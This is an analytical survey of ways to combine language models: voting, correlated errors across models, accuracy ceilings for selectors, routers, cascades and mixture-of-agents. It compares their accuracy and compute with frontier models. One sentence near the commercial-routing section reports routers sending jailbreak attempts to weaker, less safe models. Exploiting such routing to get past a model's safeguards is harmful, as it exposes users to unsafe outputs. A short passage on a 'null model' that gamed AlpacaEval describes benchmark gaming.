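In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a result closer to substitution. On GSM8K, majority voting over 40 samples raised Llama 2 13B from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that Llama 2 70B scored with one answer. The smaller model needed about 15 samples to match the larger one, which takes roughly 2.8 times the inference compute of one answer from the larger model if the answers are equally long. With voting, the smaller model also scored higher on harder mathematics (9% to 5%), but it scored lower on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge (51% to 55%), and on short programming exercises (18% to 24%). Voting also raised the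 70B model to 74% on GSM8K, so the 13B model's advantage there held only against a single answer from the 70B model.

Adding votes can raise a system's accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose a fraction α of the questions on a two-option benchmark are easy, meaning that each sample is right with probability p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with p₂ below one half. As votes are added, accuracy approaches 100% on the easy questions and zero on the hard ones, so overall accuracy approaches α. With α = 0.6, p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4, one sample is right 67% of the time and a vote over five is right 71% of the time, but accuracy then falls towards 60%. The first few votes correct most of the errors on easy questions, and further votes mainly reduce accuracy on the hard ones.

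When the easy questions are further from an even split than the hard ones, as they are here, Chen and colleagues put the best number of samples at roughly

K* = 2 × log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ],

which gives 5.2 in this example. They saw the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 judged 500 factual claims using between 2 and 1,000 calls per claim. On one claim the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote was bound to fail.

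Voting has become less useful as models have improved. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains from extra samples levelled off early in modern models, and that accuracy sometimes fell at high sample counts. Training models to reason at length seems to be one cause. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a reasoning model makes fewer errors but is more likely to repeat the same one across samples, which a vote cannot correct. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help models three times as much without reasoning as with it. The paper also reports that, across eight models and five benchmarks, none of seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence reliably beat a plain count.

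Majority voting can make small models less accurate on the problems where they most need help. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most hard science problems. Two low-compute signals, how often a few samples agreed and how uncertain the model was about each token, failed to identify the problems where voting helps, so a developer could not use them to decide when to vote. Agreement unsurprisingly failed as a signal, since samples also agree when a model tends to give the same wrong answer.

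Majority voting also requires a program that can tell which answers match. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents that operate websites propose several next actions at each step and take the most common one. On one benchmark, their success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with twenty, probably because proposals that meant the same thing were worded differently and split the vote.

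### Different models, the same mistakes

Polling several models protects against one model's habitual error, provided the others don't share it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share errors. They took the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

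For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time, when random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A pool of the best models from several companies will therefore make less varied errors than one might expect from the mix of companies.

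Shared errors also weaken verification by another model. A judge model tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. In the Helm data, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Models can agree more often than chance predicts for reasons other than shared training, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and some questions have a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000 in a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and some of that agreement reflected flaws in the test.

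Majority voting suffers when a wrong option attracts many models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

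### A ceiling on choosing

The figure of 98.4% is an upper limit for that pool, and every pool has one. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes this limit the centre of a study of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small open models. Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool answers wrongly. On those questions, any system that returns one of the models' answers must return a wrong one. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed

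1 − β.

This holds for any majority vote, weighted vote, router or cascade, because the proof requires only that the output be a member's answer. The limit was familiar in older work on combining classifiers, as Chen acknowledges. An oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks a right answer whenever the pool contains one, would reach the limit exactly. Coverage is the same quantity for a pool of k samples from one model.

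A selector can improve on the single best model by at most that model's error rate minus β, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. If the best model is wrong on 16% of questions and the whole pool is wrong on 5%, the most a selector can gain is 11 points. A developer can measure this before building anything by running the pool on graded questions and counting those that every model missed. A standard confidence interval for a proportion then gives a cautious lower bound on β. If a pool misses 17 questions out of 330, β is very likely at least 0.030. With a best model at 83.6%, no selector could be expected to add more than about 13 points, and the developer can stop there if running the extra models would cost more than that gain is worth.

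A pool of small models can match a frontier model only if the pool's ceiling, 1 − β, is at least as high as the frontier model's accuracy. Chen's pools include frontier models, so their ceilings are higher than those of a pool without them.

### What correlation leaves out

Researchers usually describe the variety in a pool by its average pairwise correlation, ρ, which measures how far any two models tend to fail on the same questions. Chen gives a small example to show that ρ cannot determine β. Take three models that are each wrong half the time, with any two of them both wrong a quarter of the time, as if their errors were unrelated. There are at least two ways for this to happen:

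| | All right | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Pool B | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

Every model has the same accuracy in both pools, and every pair of models has zero correlation. Yet a perfect selector would always succeed with Pool A and fail a quarter of the time with Pool B. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote would do better with Pool B, scoring 75% against 25% with Pool A. Finding the ceiling on a selector's accuracy therefore requires counting how often all the models fail together.

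### How often every model fails

Chen's main measurements come from four sets of questions:

| Task | Models | Questions | All-wrong questions | β (95% interval) | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 (0.030–0.081) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 (0.026–0.176) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | about 0 (up to 0.03) | 84.6% | about 100% |
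| GPQA, without options | 18 | 79 | 10 | 0.127 (0.062–0.220) | 77% | 87.3% |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Chen removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. The all-wrong rate rose from about zero to 0.127, which suggests that the format matters more than the subject. The 77% in the last row comes from a comparison of the eleven models that took both versions. The best of these models scored 91% with the options.

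Luck accounts for at least part of this. If just ten of the 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. The 100% ceiling on multiple-choice GPQA is therefore weak evidence of what the models know. The pools also differ in size, and 18 models are more likely than 52 to all miss the same question.

The estimates rest on very few all-wrong questions: 17 in mathematics, 5 in programming and 10 in open-ended science. A few more or fewer would change β considerably, as the wide intervals show. The open-ended science count also depends on the grading rule. It would rise to 19 if an answer counted as right only when all the judges accepted it, and fall to 3 if one judge were enough. The true rate may be higher, because the 79 questions are those for which Chen had a usable answer from all 18 models, and the questions left out were harder.

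A faulty grader can also produce an all-wrong question. In programming, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct program. The mathematics results depend on software that extracts a final answer and compares it with the answer key. An earlier version underrated one model by 26 percentage points. Chen then regraded everything, but a few of the 17 failures could still be grading errors. A second, harder set of mathematics problems gave a similar rate of 0.044 (13 all-wrong questions out of 298).

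The pool also leaves out "thinking" versions of the models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These would probably solve some of the 17 mathematics problems and raise the ceiling. β depends on both the pool and the set of questions, so adding a model can change it.

### Two readings of the Gaussian model

One could hope to calculate β from pairwise correlations after all, by assuming that errors follow a regular pattern. The usual choice is a Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each model's performance on a question is the sum of a shared part U, which stands for how hard the question is for everyone, and a private part ξ, both drawn from a bell curve:

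Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ.

The model fails when Z falls below a threshold set by its overall error rate. The correlation ρ controls how much of the result the models share.

Before Chen's study, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used this model to show why ensembles stop improving. For true-or-false questions and models of equal accuracy a, they proved that the error rate of an unlimited pool, combined in the best possible way, approaches

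Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With a = 80% and ρ = 0.55, this is 13%. An infinite number of such models would therefore cut the error rate only from 20% to 13%. If ρ were 0.2, it would fall to 3%.

The value ρ = 0.55 is the measured average correlation among 12 models on medical exam questions rewritten as true-or-false statements. Correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. The paper's method for choosing a pool considers both the models' accuracy and the new information they add. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9%, so using five well-chosen models reduced it by roughly half a point.

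Turkmen and colleagues also report that the Gaussian model closely reproduces how often several models fail together. Chen reaches the opposite conclusion. On MATH-500, a Gaussian model with a single correlation predicts that all 67 models will fail on 2.1% of questions. A version with a separate correlation for every pair predicts 2.3%. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times the simpler prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times. (An early version of Chen's analysis put the discrepancy at 32 times, because it used the wrong kind of correlation for right-or-wrong data.)

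Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model at once. If a share π of questions does this, and each of m models otherwise fails independently with probability q, then

β = π + (1 − π) × qᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and q = 0.2, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and ten models all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models barely lowers this rate because it cannot fall below π. Under the Gaussian model, β keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. The two accounts make the same prediction for a pair of models but increasingly different predictions for larger pools. Chen observed this when drawing random subsets of the 67 models.

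The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Turkmen and colleagues studied 12 models on true-or-false statements, where a guessing model is right half the time and all the models seldom fail together. An error in the predicted frequency of such a rare outcome would be easy to miss in a chart of how many models failed on each question. Chen likewise found almost no multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong. The excess of such questions appeared in open-ended tasks and was largest in big pools. The Gaussian model is probably adequate for a modest pool answering true-or-false questions, but it probably overestimates the ceiling for a large pool writing its own answers.

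The limit that Turkmen and colleagues derived applies to voting even where β is close to zero. A few models may be right on every hard question, but a vote will miss the answer if most of the others are wrong.

### How much of the gain selectors capture

The gap between the best single model and the ceiling is often ten points or more, and most of the systems that Chen tested captured almost none of it. The router tests used 15 models and an easier mix of questions, on which the best single model scored 92.3% and an oracle scored 96.7%, so a router could gain at most 4.4 points. A simple statistical router based on the words in each question captured 9% of that gain. A stronger router did slightly worse than always using the best single model, and another did much worse. The last router, GPT-5-mini, was given each question and a description of every model's strengths, but it chose the best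 single model every time and so gained nothing.

Chen argues that the wording of a question contains little information about which model will be right when good models disagree. Chen may be right, but the experiment was small, and the interval for the simple router runs from a loss equal to 67% of the possible gain to a capture of 50% of it. Chen had not kept the text of the questions for the larger pools, where there was more to gain, so nobody trained a router on them.

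Simple majority voting tended to lower accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, and 2 points lower on the easier mix.

Differences in model quality can cause such losses even without shared errors. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one. Weighting the votes by accuracy would prevent this, but the best weights would give the strong model more weight than the other two combined, so the result would always match its answer.

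Variety did help when Chen compared models of similar quality. The six models scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and three answers from different models beat three from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 ways of splitting the models' sampled answers. On MATH-500 it was 2 points, which was within the range of chance. Models that make different errors are therefore worth combining if none is much better than the rest, but the benefit is small compared with the gap between a typical small model and a frontier one.

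### Systems that write a new answer

The 1 − β limit applies only to systems that return one of the answers used to measure β. If two models estimate a quantity as 90 and 110 and the true value is 100, a selector will be wrong whichever estimate it picks, but the average of the two is correct. A synthesiser can do something similar with text, for instance by combining the correct first half of one solution with the correct second half of another.

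Models can also be combined while they write. In token-by-token ensembling, each of n models gives a probability for the next token y after the text so far, and the system draws the token from the weighted average

P(y) = λ₁P₁(y) + λ₂P₂(y) + … + λₙPₙ(y),

where the weights λ add up to 1. Because every model continues from text that the others have influenced, the result may be an answer that none of them would have written alone.

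This normally requires every model to process every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, point out that a system can instead pick one model at random to generate each token, using the weights as probabilities, and that this leaves each token's probability exactly the same. A model that hasn't been picked for several tokens must process them before it generates another, but it can do so in one pass. In their tests, this method ran 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than ordinary token-by-token ensembling with practically the same accuracy. They describe the improvement over a single model as modest and smaller than what a router trained to choose a model for each token could achieve.

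The ceiling measured on the models' original answers applies to debate if the system returns one of those answers, but not if a model reads the others' arguments and arrives at an answer that nobody had proposed. Drawing more samples from each model also adds new answers, which can lower β for the enlarged pool but cannot raise it.

A system that is free of the ceiling may still fail to exceed it. When every model misunderstands a question in the same way, their answers give a synthesiser little information beyond the shared mistake. The synthesiser can also discard a correct answer that a simple vote would have returned.

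## Sending each question to one model: routers and cascades

Voting and synthesis need an answer from every model in the pool. A router calls only one model for each question, so each answer takes about as much compute as an ordinary one. But the router has to predict which model will succeed before any of them answers.

### Building a router

The developer collects a few thousand questions with known answers, runs every model in the pool on all of them, and records which answers were right and what each one cost. The developer then trains a predictor to estimate the probability qᵢ that model i will answer a new question correctly, given the question's text. Most predictors work from an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the text so that similar questions get similar lists.

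Some predictors need no training. A nearest-neighbour router finds the stored questions most similar to the new one and calls the model that did best on them. *The Avengers* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the stored questions into 64 clusters and records each model's score in each. The router finds the cluster nearest to a new question and calls the model with the highest score there. To add a model to the pool, the developer only has to run it on the stored questions.

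The router also needs an estimate, in money, of the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose the small model costs 0.1 cents per question, the large one costs 2 cents, and a wrong answer does 10 cents of harm. If the small model has a 60% chance of being right and the large one 90%, the expected cost including harm is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1 cents for the small model and 2 + 1 = 3 cents for the large one, so the router should call the large model. On an easier question, where the chances are 95% and 97%, the expected costs are 0.6 and 2.3 cents, so the router should call the small model.

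This amounts to choosing the model with the highest value of

qᵢ − λcᵢ,

where cᵢ is the model's cost and λ is one divided by the harm of an error. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that a rule of this form gives the highest expected quality for a given budget, taking the estimates as correct. A developer who has a budget but no price for errors can try different values of λ on the stored questions until the average cost fits.

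### Building a cascade

A cascade runs the small model first and then measures that model's confidence in its answer, for example from the probabilities it gave to its own tokens or from how often several samples agree. If confidence falls below a cut-off, the question goes to the large model.

If the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 20, and the cascade passes 30% of questions on to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, or 35% of the cost of always using the large model. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would cost 6.7, because those questions would skip the small model. The saving shrinks as the price gap narrows. If the large model cost 2, the cascade would cost 1.6, or 80% of the cost of always using the large model.

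A cascade's accuracy depends on which questions it escalates. Suppose the small model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the large model gets 900. The cascade escalates 300 questions, 200 that the small model got wrong and 100 that it got right, and the large model answers 240 of them correctly. With the 600 right answers kept from the small model, the cascade gets 840 right, 60 fewer than the large model alone. Escalating 300 questions at random would give 760 on average, so using the confidence signal to choose them adds 80 right answers.

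FrugalGPT (2023) made cascades of this kind popular. It calls models in order of price, and a trained scorer decides whether each answer is good enough to return. RouteLLM (2024) is a router for one strong and one weak model. It learns from people's preferences between models' answers, and calls the strong model when the estimated chance that the strong model's answer would be better passes a threshold.

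*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested FrugalGPT and RouteLLM with GPT-5 as the strong model and Qwen3-235B, a much cheaper open model, as the weak one. GPT-5 alone averaged 66.0% over ten benchmarks. FrugalGPT averaged 59.7% at 47% of GPT-5's cost, while choosing randomly between the two models would have averaged about 60.2% at the same cost. RouteLLM averaged 67.7% at 89% of GPT-5's cost. It matched GPT-5 almost exactly on eight benchmarks and beat it on the other two, where Qwen3-235B outscored GPT-5.

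### One theory for both

A router relies on estimates made before any model answers, while a cascade relies mainly on estimates made afterwards. Dekoninck and his co-authors treat each step of a cascade as a new routing decision. The system can stop, run the next model, or plan to run the next two or more, and each option has an expected quality and a total cost. A fixed confidence cut-off ignores some of this information. When a question is too hard for both models, the small model's low confidence sends it to the large model, even though the large model will probably fail too.

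Their combined method, cascade routing, also drops the fixed order. It can start with any model, skip some, or try a cheap model after an expensive one has given a poor answer. They tested it on RouterBench, a collection of eleven models' answers to questions from seven benchmarks, and simulated the quality estimates by adding random noise to the true results. The scores are averages over a range of budgets:

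| Method | Accurate estimates | Very noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of the most cost-effective models | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Routing | 83.3% | 72.5% |
| Cascade | 84.4% | 70.3% |
| Cascade routing | 87.3% | 74.2% |

Most of the advantage over a random mix disappears when the estimates are very noisy. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software bugs, cascade routing with ten models scored 54.2%, compared with 40.5% for the random mix, but this assumed that the system could run the benchmark's own grading tests on every answer. When Dekoninck and colleagues used estimates that a real system could compute, such as token probabilities, cascade routing improved on the simpler methods by at most 1.2%.

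### How well trained routers predict

The main question is therefore how good real routers' estimates are. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same data for every method. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and a nearest-neighbour router came second. The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle.

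The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general. That is enough for most questions, but not for those that only a few models can answer, which made up 13% of RouterBench and accounted for 64% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Ten times more training data, larger networks and extra fine-tuning together raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average. Lucky guesses explain little of the gap on the benchmark where Lu and colleagues checked. When they used a majority of ten answers to decide whether a model could solve a question, the oracle's score fell by only one point.

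They suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's answer before choosing. *Slm-mux* (2025) has each model answer five times, then returns the majority answer from the model whose samples agree most. With GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method scored 60.1% on GPQA's science questions, against 51.1% for the better model alone. But it takes ten answers per question, so it loses the main advantage of routing, which is that only one model has to answer.

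Li and colleagues found a larger benefit from routing among 13 flagship models. The best router, Avengers-Pro, averaged 68.6% over ten benchmarks, 2.6 points above GPT-5, and at another setting it matched GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Several of the researchers also developed Avengers-Pro, so this is not an independent test. The whole gain came from three benchmarks, and the router did slightly worse than GPT-5 on the other seven. On SWE-Bench it scored 35.2% against GPT-5's 16.7%, because other models in the pool were better at that task. Picking the best model for each benchmark in hindsight would have averaged 69.2%, so a router that only recognised the type of question could have achieved the entire improvement. Chen's test, in which trained routers captured almost none of the possible gain, used an easier mix of questions on which the best single model was already close to the ceiling.

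*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test and the least favorable to routers. It ran six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 questions covering mathematics, programming, office work and other tasks. It compared each one with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, mixed to give the same average cost. No router beat the random choice. They scored 1.0 to 10.5 points lower, and every gap except the smallest was statistically clear. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which built its own router for the study, but that router did not beat the random choice either.

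This is partly because the cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 at 4% of its cost, which left a router little to gain. Even when routing used perfect information about how hard each question was, a well-chosen pair of models came within a point of the best pool of any size.

The usual way of scoring routers, by accuracy for a given cost, also rewards some strange behaviour. In a standard model of test results, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Escalating from a model with ability 0 to one with ability 2 then raises the chance of success by

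σ(2 − d) − σ(−d).

This is 46 points at d = 1 but 4 points at d = 5, where both models usually fail. A router that maximises accuracy per dollar will therefore leave the hardest questions with the cheap model. It will also tend to escalate questions with short answers, because long answers cost more but count the same towards accuracy. In one comparison, escalating the 20% of questions with the shortest answers scored 1.6 points less than escalating the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price.

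Wang and colleagues also found little specialisation among their 26 models. Describing each model by eight separate strengths, as well as its overall ability, only slightly improved predictions of which questions it would answer. Li and his co-authors, however, report that different models lead in different fields. Their small models included ones tuned for finance, medicine and programming, whereas Wang's pool was mainly recent general-purpose models. The case for a large pool probably gets weaker as general-purpose models improve in every field.

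### Routing in commercial products

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. This router failed for part of the first day, and Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). *RouterArena* (2025), a public ranking of routers, put Microsoft Azure's router first. GPT-5's router came seventh because it could choose only from a restricted pool of models. The router from Not Diamond, a company that specialises in routing, came twelfth because it often chose expensive models.

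In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that their questions would go to GPT-5.2 Instant by default, and attributes the change to costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* links it to users' preference for fast answers. Under either explanation, OpenAI had very detailed data on its users' questions and decided that automatic switching wasn't worth keeping for most users.

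Other companies sell routing as a service. OpenRouter's automatic router averaged 49.7% on the nine benchmarks in Li's study that it could run. GPT-5, one of the models in OpenRouter's pool, averaged 65.6% on the same nine. Routing can also weaken safeguards. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes routers that sent attempts to trick a model into misbehaving to weaker and less safe models.

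### Cheaper answers from the same training run

Almost all of these savings are in inference. A cascade that escalates 30% of its questions to GPT-5 may cut the bill by two thirds, but it replaces no training compute, because someone still has to train GPT-5. The same is true of a router that calls GPT-5 for one question in a hundred.

Testing whether routing can replace training compute requires removing every heavily trained model from the pool and measuring how well the rest perform. Limiting the pool to cheap commercial models is not enough, because a model with a low price per token may still have had a large training run.

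### Pools of small models

*The Avengers* makes the best-known claim for such a pool. Zhang and his co-authors selected ten open models with seven to nine billion parameters from a list of 22, and used the clustering router to choose one for each question. The chosen model answered ten times and the system took a majority vote, except on programming tasks, where voting does not apply directly. The pool averaged 70.5% over 15 benchmarks, against 69.2% for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The pool scored higher than GPT-4.1 on nine of the 15.

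Nearly all of that lead comes from the MBPP programming exercises, where the pool scored 76.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 57.7%, far below the older GPT-4o's 82.6%. Without MBPP, the two averages are nearly equal (70.1% and 70.0%). A tie would still be impressive for models this small. The pool did much better than GPT-4.1 on AIME (61.7% to 45.0%), but much worse on medical questions (73.9% to 88.8%) and GPQA (55.8% to 62.1%).

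Routing accounts for only part of the pool's performance. Using the best small model for each benchmark would have averaged 69.6%. Outside programming, the pool scored 59.2% with one answer per question and 67.0% with the vote. Zhang and colleagues do not describe giving GPT-4.1 a vote. On AIME, the pool scored the same as one of its members, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The study compared the pool with three GPT models that do not reason at length, but not with DeepSeek-R1 itself.

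*LLMRouterBench* allows a comparison with a stronger rival. It includes 20 small models, some of them newer than those in *The Avengers*, and tests the same clustering router. Over 15 benchmarks the router averaged 71.9%, against 68.0% for the best single model, Qwen3-8B. Four of these benchmarks also appear in the tests of GPT-5:

| Benchmark | Best small model on that benchmark | Small models with router | GPT-5 |
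|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 78.9% | 71.1% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.6% | 65.2% | 85.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.3% | 59.3% | 84.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 71.3% | 70.0% | 88.5% |

The pool trailed GPT-5 by 17 to 25 points, and the router never beat whichever small model was best on a given benchmark. The gap was largest in science and smallest in mathematics, though each AIME mathematics test used only 18 questions. The MMLU-Pro scores come from question sets of different sizes. The small models' results omit benchmarks on which all of them did very poorly, so a comparison over every task would favour GPT-5 by more.

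An oracle choosing among the 20 small models for each question would have scored 97% on GPQA. Lucky guesses inflate that score because GPQA is multiple-choice, so it overstates how much a better router could gain.

These pools do use much less training compute per model. If Qwen3-8B was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-1.7B, the 6ND rule gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Training twenty models of that scale from scratch would therefore take about as much compute as training the Llama model. The total for this pool is probably lower, since many of its members are tuned versions of the same few base models, but it excludes the compute used to train the large models whose solutions some of them learned from.

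Later studies of small pools mostly don't compare them with the strongest large models of the time. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) reports an average of 84.0% for its router, 6.8 points above Llama 3.3 70B, a model that was then nearly two years old. The router sent most of its AIME questions to a single member, Qwen3-Coder-30B. In *OrchSLM* (2026), the best pool of four small models scored 44.3% on GPQA, about four points above its best member and far below GPT-5's 2025 score.

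Specialist models help most when the type of question is obvious. Dekoninck and his co-authors combined Qwen models tuned for mathematics with others tuned for programming, and gave the router a label showing which benchmark each question came from. Routing scored 58.2%, against 45.2% for a random mix. Without such labels, a router can choose the wrong model, which can sharply reduce accuracy. The router in *ScoutRoute* (2026) chose the intended specialist for about 72% of questions. The mathematics specialist scored 86.3% on school mathematics, but accuracy on programming exercises was only 15.6% when the router did not choose the programming specialist.

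## Layered ensembles: models that rewrite each other's answers

A layered ensemble collects answers from the whole pool and then has another model read them and write a new one, whereas a router picks a model before any model has answered. The new answer can be one that no member gave, so the 1 − β ceiling on selectors does not apply. The extra reading and writing multiply the inference compute.

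### The mixture-of-agents algorithm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, set out the standard design. In the first layer, n models, called proposers, answer the question x₁ without seeing one another's work. A program places the n answers in a fixed prompt along with the question and sends this to every model in the second layer. Each of those models writes a fresh answer, and the program passes the new answers on in the same way. If Aᵢⱼ is model j in layer i, the input to the next layer is

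xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕[Aᵢ₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁,

where ⊕ means putting the answers into the prompt and + means joining two texts. The last layer has only one model, the synthesiser, and the user sees its answer. The prompt warns that some of the answers may be biased or wrong, and asks for a better reply instead of a copy. None of the models needs further training.

With three layers and six models, the system makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls. Suppose the question has q tokens and every answer has a tokens. The calls generate 13a tokens. Each call reads the question, each of the six in the second layer also reads six answers, and so does the synthesiser, so the system reads 13q + 42a tokens. For a 100-token question and 500-token answers, it processes 28,800 tokens, while a single model processes 600. If the models are equally large, the 2N rule puts the inference compute at 48 times that of a single answer,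 even without counting the fixed prompt. Reading other models' answers accounts for nearly three quarters of this compute.

A two-layer version makes seven calls and uses 12 times the compute of a single answer. Compute rises quickly as layers get wider, because every model in a middle layer reads every answer from the layer before. With twelve models per layer instead of six, a three-layer version would read 156 answers instead of 42. The user also has to wait, since the system cannot show the first word until the synthesiser starts writing.

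### The AlpacaEval result

Wang and his co-authors built a three-layer system from six open models, with Qwen1.5-110B as the synthesiser. It scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57.5%. The best of the six open models scored 51.3% alone. With two layers and the same synthesiser, the system scored 61.3%. Adding the third layer therefore raised the score by about four points, but it took four times the compute.

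This looked like strong evidence that a pool of weaker models could match a frontier model. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so the amount of training the pool replaced is unknown. The lead was much smaller on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten. The pool scored 9.25 to GPT-4o's 9.19, and the older GPT-4 Turbo beat both with 9.31.

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4-based judge to compare answers to 805 instructions of the kind people give to chatbots. Such judges favour long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a statistical model predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the system being tested and the difference in length, so that the effect of length can be removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes,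 from 0.93 to 0.98. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, warned when introducing a rival benchmark that rank correlations ignore the uncertainty in scores and can hide disagreements about the top models.

The benchmark lost credibility that year, when *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) described a "null model" that scored 86.5% by returning the same irrelevant text for every instruction. The null model is still at the top of the official leaderboard, which, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, has not changed since December 27, 2024, and so includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026.

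An ordinary mixture-of-agents involves no such cheating, but its 65.1% shows only that a GPT-4 judge favoured its answers. Layering may be particularly effective at raising such a judge's scores, because the synthesiser can combine attractive details from several drafts. In one of Wang's examples, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". The synthesiser's reply took the two musicians' backgrounds from one draft and the song's 12 weeks at the top of the American charts from another, and the judge scored it 0.99.

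### Six answers from one model

The main challenge came from Self-MoA, which draws all its proposals from the single best model in the pool. Li and colleagues used it to beat the six-model mixture on AlpacaEval, 65.7% to 59.1%. The best model was WizardLM-2-8x22B, and both systems had two layers and the same synthesiser.

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their two-layer tests, six different proposers scored 61.3% and six answers from one model scored 56.7%. Li and colleagues suspected that this model was a weak choice, but the original paper did not name it next to the result. It was almost certainly Qwen1.5-110B, because another table in the paper gives exactly 56.7% when that model is the only proposer. The same table gives 63.8% for WizardLM, so the first mixture-of-agents paper already included a stronger single proposer that beat the six-model mixture.

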